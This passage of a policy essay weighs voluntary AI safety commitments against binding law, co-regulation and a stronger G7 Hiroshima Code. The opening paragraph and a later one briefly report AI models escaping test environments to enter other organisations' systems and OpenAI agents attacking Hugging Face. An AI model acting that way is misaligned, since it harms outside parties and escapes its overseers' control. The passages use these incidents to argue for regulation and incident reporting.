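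Other companies besides OpenAI had this kind of failure. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and that Meta also disclosed an incident in testing. Each company could see only its own cases until the others published theirs. A regulator that received every report could have spotted the pattern earlier.

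Developers are usually the best judges of which safeguard will work on their own model, but they have no special expertise in deciding how much risk the public should accept, and they have a financial interest in that decision.

### The case for law

#### The harm falls on outsiders

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that the costs of unsafe decisions by AI developers "are borne by the American people", and he calls for liability and regulation. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on preventing the accident, although doing so would avoid $5 billion in expected damage.

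Supporters of soft law can reply that courts already make companies pay for harm, so officials need not prescribe safeguards in advance. Liability works for ordinary accidents, where the company can afford the damages, but it works badly for catastrophes. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover one. Liability is also a form of law, so anyone who relies on it accepts that voluntary duties are not enough by themselves.

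#### Rivals punish the careful

As the two-firm game showed, a careful company can lose business to a careless one unless the careless one faces a penalty. The best reply to this argument for binding law is that a national law leaves the same problem between companies in different countries. If the United States slowed its own developers, Chinese ones could catch up.

The EU reduces this problem by applying its law to any company that sells in its market, but it cannot regulate a developer that stays out. The argument about rivals therefore supports an international agreement. Team Human, a public campaign that began in autumn 2026, demands one that would slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Center for AI Safety newsletter). A treaty would be much harder to achieve than a statute, and governments would need a way to check that other countries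 were complying.

#### Companies can withdraw their promises

The largest AI companies weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures of good governance, partly because companies revise them unilaterally and the people affected cannot contest their decisions. The paper also stated in April that no institution could compel a laboratory to delay or withdraw a model. Since August, the European Commission has had this power in the EU.

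Companies have a good reason to want some freedom to revise their safeguards, because the science is changing and a safeguard that made sense in 2024 may be useless now. Under the Seoul commitments, according to the copy in AGORA, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

Legislators also weaken their own rules. New York sharply cut the maximum penalties in its AI law before the law took effect. But that change needed a public vote in the legislature and the governor's signature, while a company's managers can rewrite a safety policy in private and announce it afterwards.

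In the September 2023 version of the White House commitments, companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so the companies' stated intention still applies unless state or European law counts.

#### The public cannot check

Under voluntary duties, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The public is not necessarily better informed under binding law, because some of what companies send to officials in California and the EU stays confidential.

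The advantage of law is that officials can demand evidence that a company couldn't safely publish, such as details of its security. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The article notes that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents. OpenAI's report to the AI Office is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the law works, because a company that disclosed the attack publicly might have told European officials anyway.

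### Soft law as a trial stage

Many supporters of voluntary duties see them as a step towards law. According to webindia123, the signatories of the Joint Commitment wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The paper on the Gulf states calls soft-law texts "proto-statutes", because they get companies used to future duties and help train the lawyers, auditors and engineers who will enforce them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes soft law as a transitional tool that can build momentum towards treaties.

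Voluntary duties have become law at least once. Anthropic published a safety policy voluntarily in 2023, companies promised similar frameworks at Seoul in 2024, and California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2025. By then legislators could see what companies were able to write, so it was hard for companies to argue that the duty was impossible.

In other countries, the trial stage did not lead to binding duties. Canada published its voluntary code in 2023 to cover the period before its planned AI law, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Japan's ruling party proposed a law in February 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities. Parliament instead passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no such duties.

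A trial of voluntary duties needs a deadline and a test of success, and the Joint Commitment has neither. Congress could set both, for example by announcing that it will legislate unless all six companies complete an independent audit and publish a summary by the end of 2027. Without such a condition, a company can praise the idea of future law indefinitely, and the pledge may even reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

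### Co-regulation

Co-regulation gives a voluntary code legal effect from the start. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes such a code only if following it creates a formal presumption that a company meets a legal duty already in force. It excludes pledges made in anticipation of a future law.

The EU Code of Practice comes close to passing this test, but the AI Act reserves the formal presumption for harmonised European standards.

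A legislature can also refer to a technical standard in a statute. A statute that names one edition becomes outdated when the standard changes, but if it refers to whichever edition is current, the private body that writes the standard can change the law without a vote in the legislature. A regulator could solve this by approving each new edition, though this would cause some delay.

Co-regulation answers most of the Japanese ministries' objections to law, because experts can update the details while the duty stays the same. The main danger is that large developers, which have the most staff to send to drafting meetings, may shape the details to suit themselves.

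### Proposals for a stronger Hiroshima Code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, look for common ground between countries that prefer soft law and countries that prefer binding rules. The two legal scholars, who work at Kyoto and Hitotsubashi universities, compared the Code with the policies of G7 members and found a large overlap. They argue that each country could refer to the Code in its own rules or adopt similar content, so that a developer would not have to satisfy several incompatible systems. They also think that the Code is too vague to be of much practical use, and they propose a second version with these additions:

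- **Vocabulary:** a shared glossary and an agreed way to identify advanced systems, for instance by training compute or the size of the dataset.
- **Risks:** a fuller list, including false outputs, copyright infringement and job losses, with categories based on how much harm a system could do.
- **Reports:** standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incidents.
- **Checks:** certification and registration of high-risk advanced systems, and repeated audits that follow common procedures.
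- **Redress:** quick, cheap ways for people harmed by AI to settle disputes.
- **Scope:** limits on governments' own use of AI, and possibly duties for the companies that deploy advanced systems and for their users.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote before the Reporting Framework opened, and the OECD has since made some progress towards a standard report. The G7 has added neither a precise definition of an advanced system nor certification.

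A common format for incident reports is probably the most useful of these proposals for its cost. New York and California set different deadlines, but both could accept the same form, and so could Japan's ministries on a voluntary basis. Certification would cost far more, and it would add to the fixed costs that burden small developers unless governments limited it to the most dangerous systems.

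On redress, Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof, so that a developer might have to show that its model did not cause an injury. This could help a patient who suspects that an AI system gave a hospital bad advice but cannot see the developer's records. Only courts or legislatures can change the burden of proof, so this part of a stronger Code would depend on national law.

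### Who holds which position

The Japanese ministries and the Trump administration both prefer voluntary duties, but the ministries put more stress on constant revision. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks treated the Joint Commitment as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. France combines the two approaches. President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call, whose signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, and the AI Act already binds developers that sell in France.

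The companies that signed the Joint Commitment disagree about what should come next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" and wants mandatory testing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start", but Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, the argument that binding safety duties would hold back innovation is much weaker.

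Think tanks are divided too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Campaign groups mostly want binding rules. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The Center for AI Safety was more hopeful about the White House commitments in 2023. It strongly supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that they would "set the stage" for binding ones.

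The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make its danger thresholds measurable and "externally enforceable", and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also asks the company to make its lobbying consistent with its safety promises. The institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, its advice to the Trump administration, called for mandatory off-switches and strong antitrust enforcement in the AI industry. The institute therefore wants binding rules on both safety and competition, while the leading developers have asked for an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate on safety.
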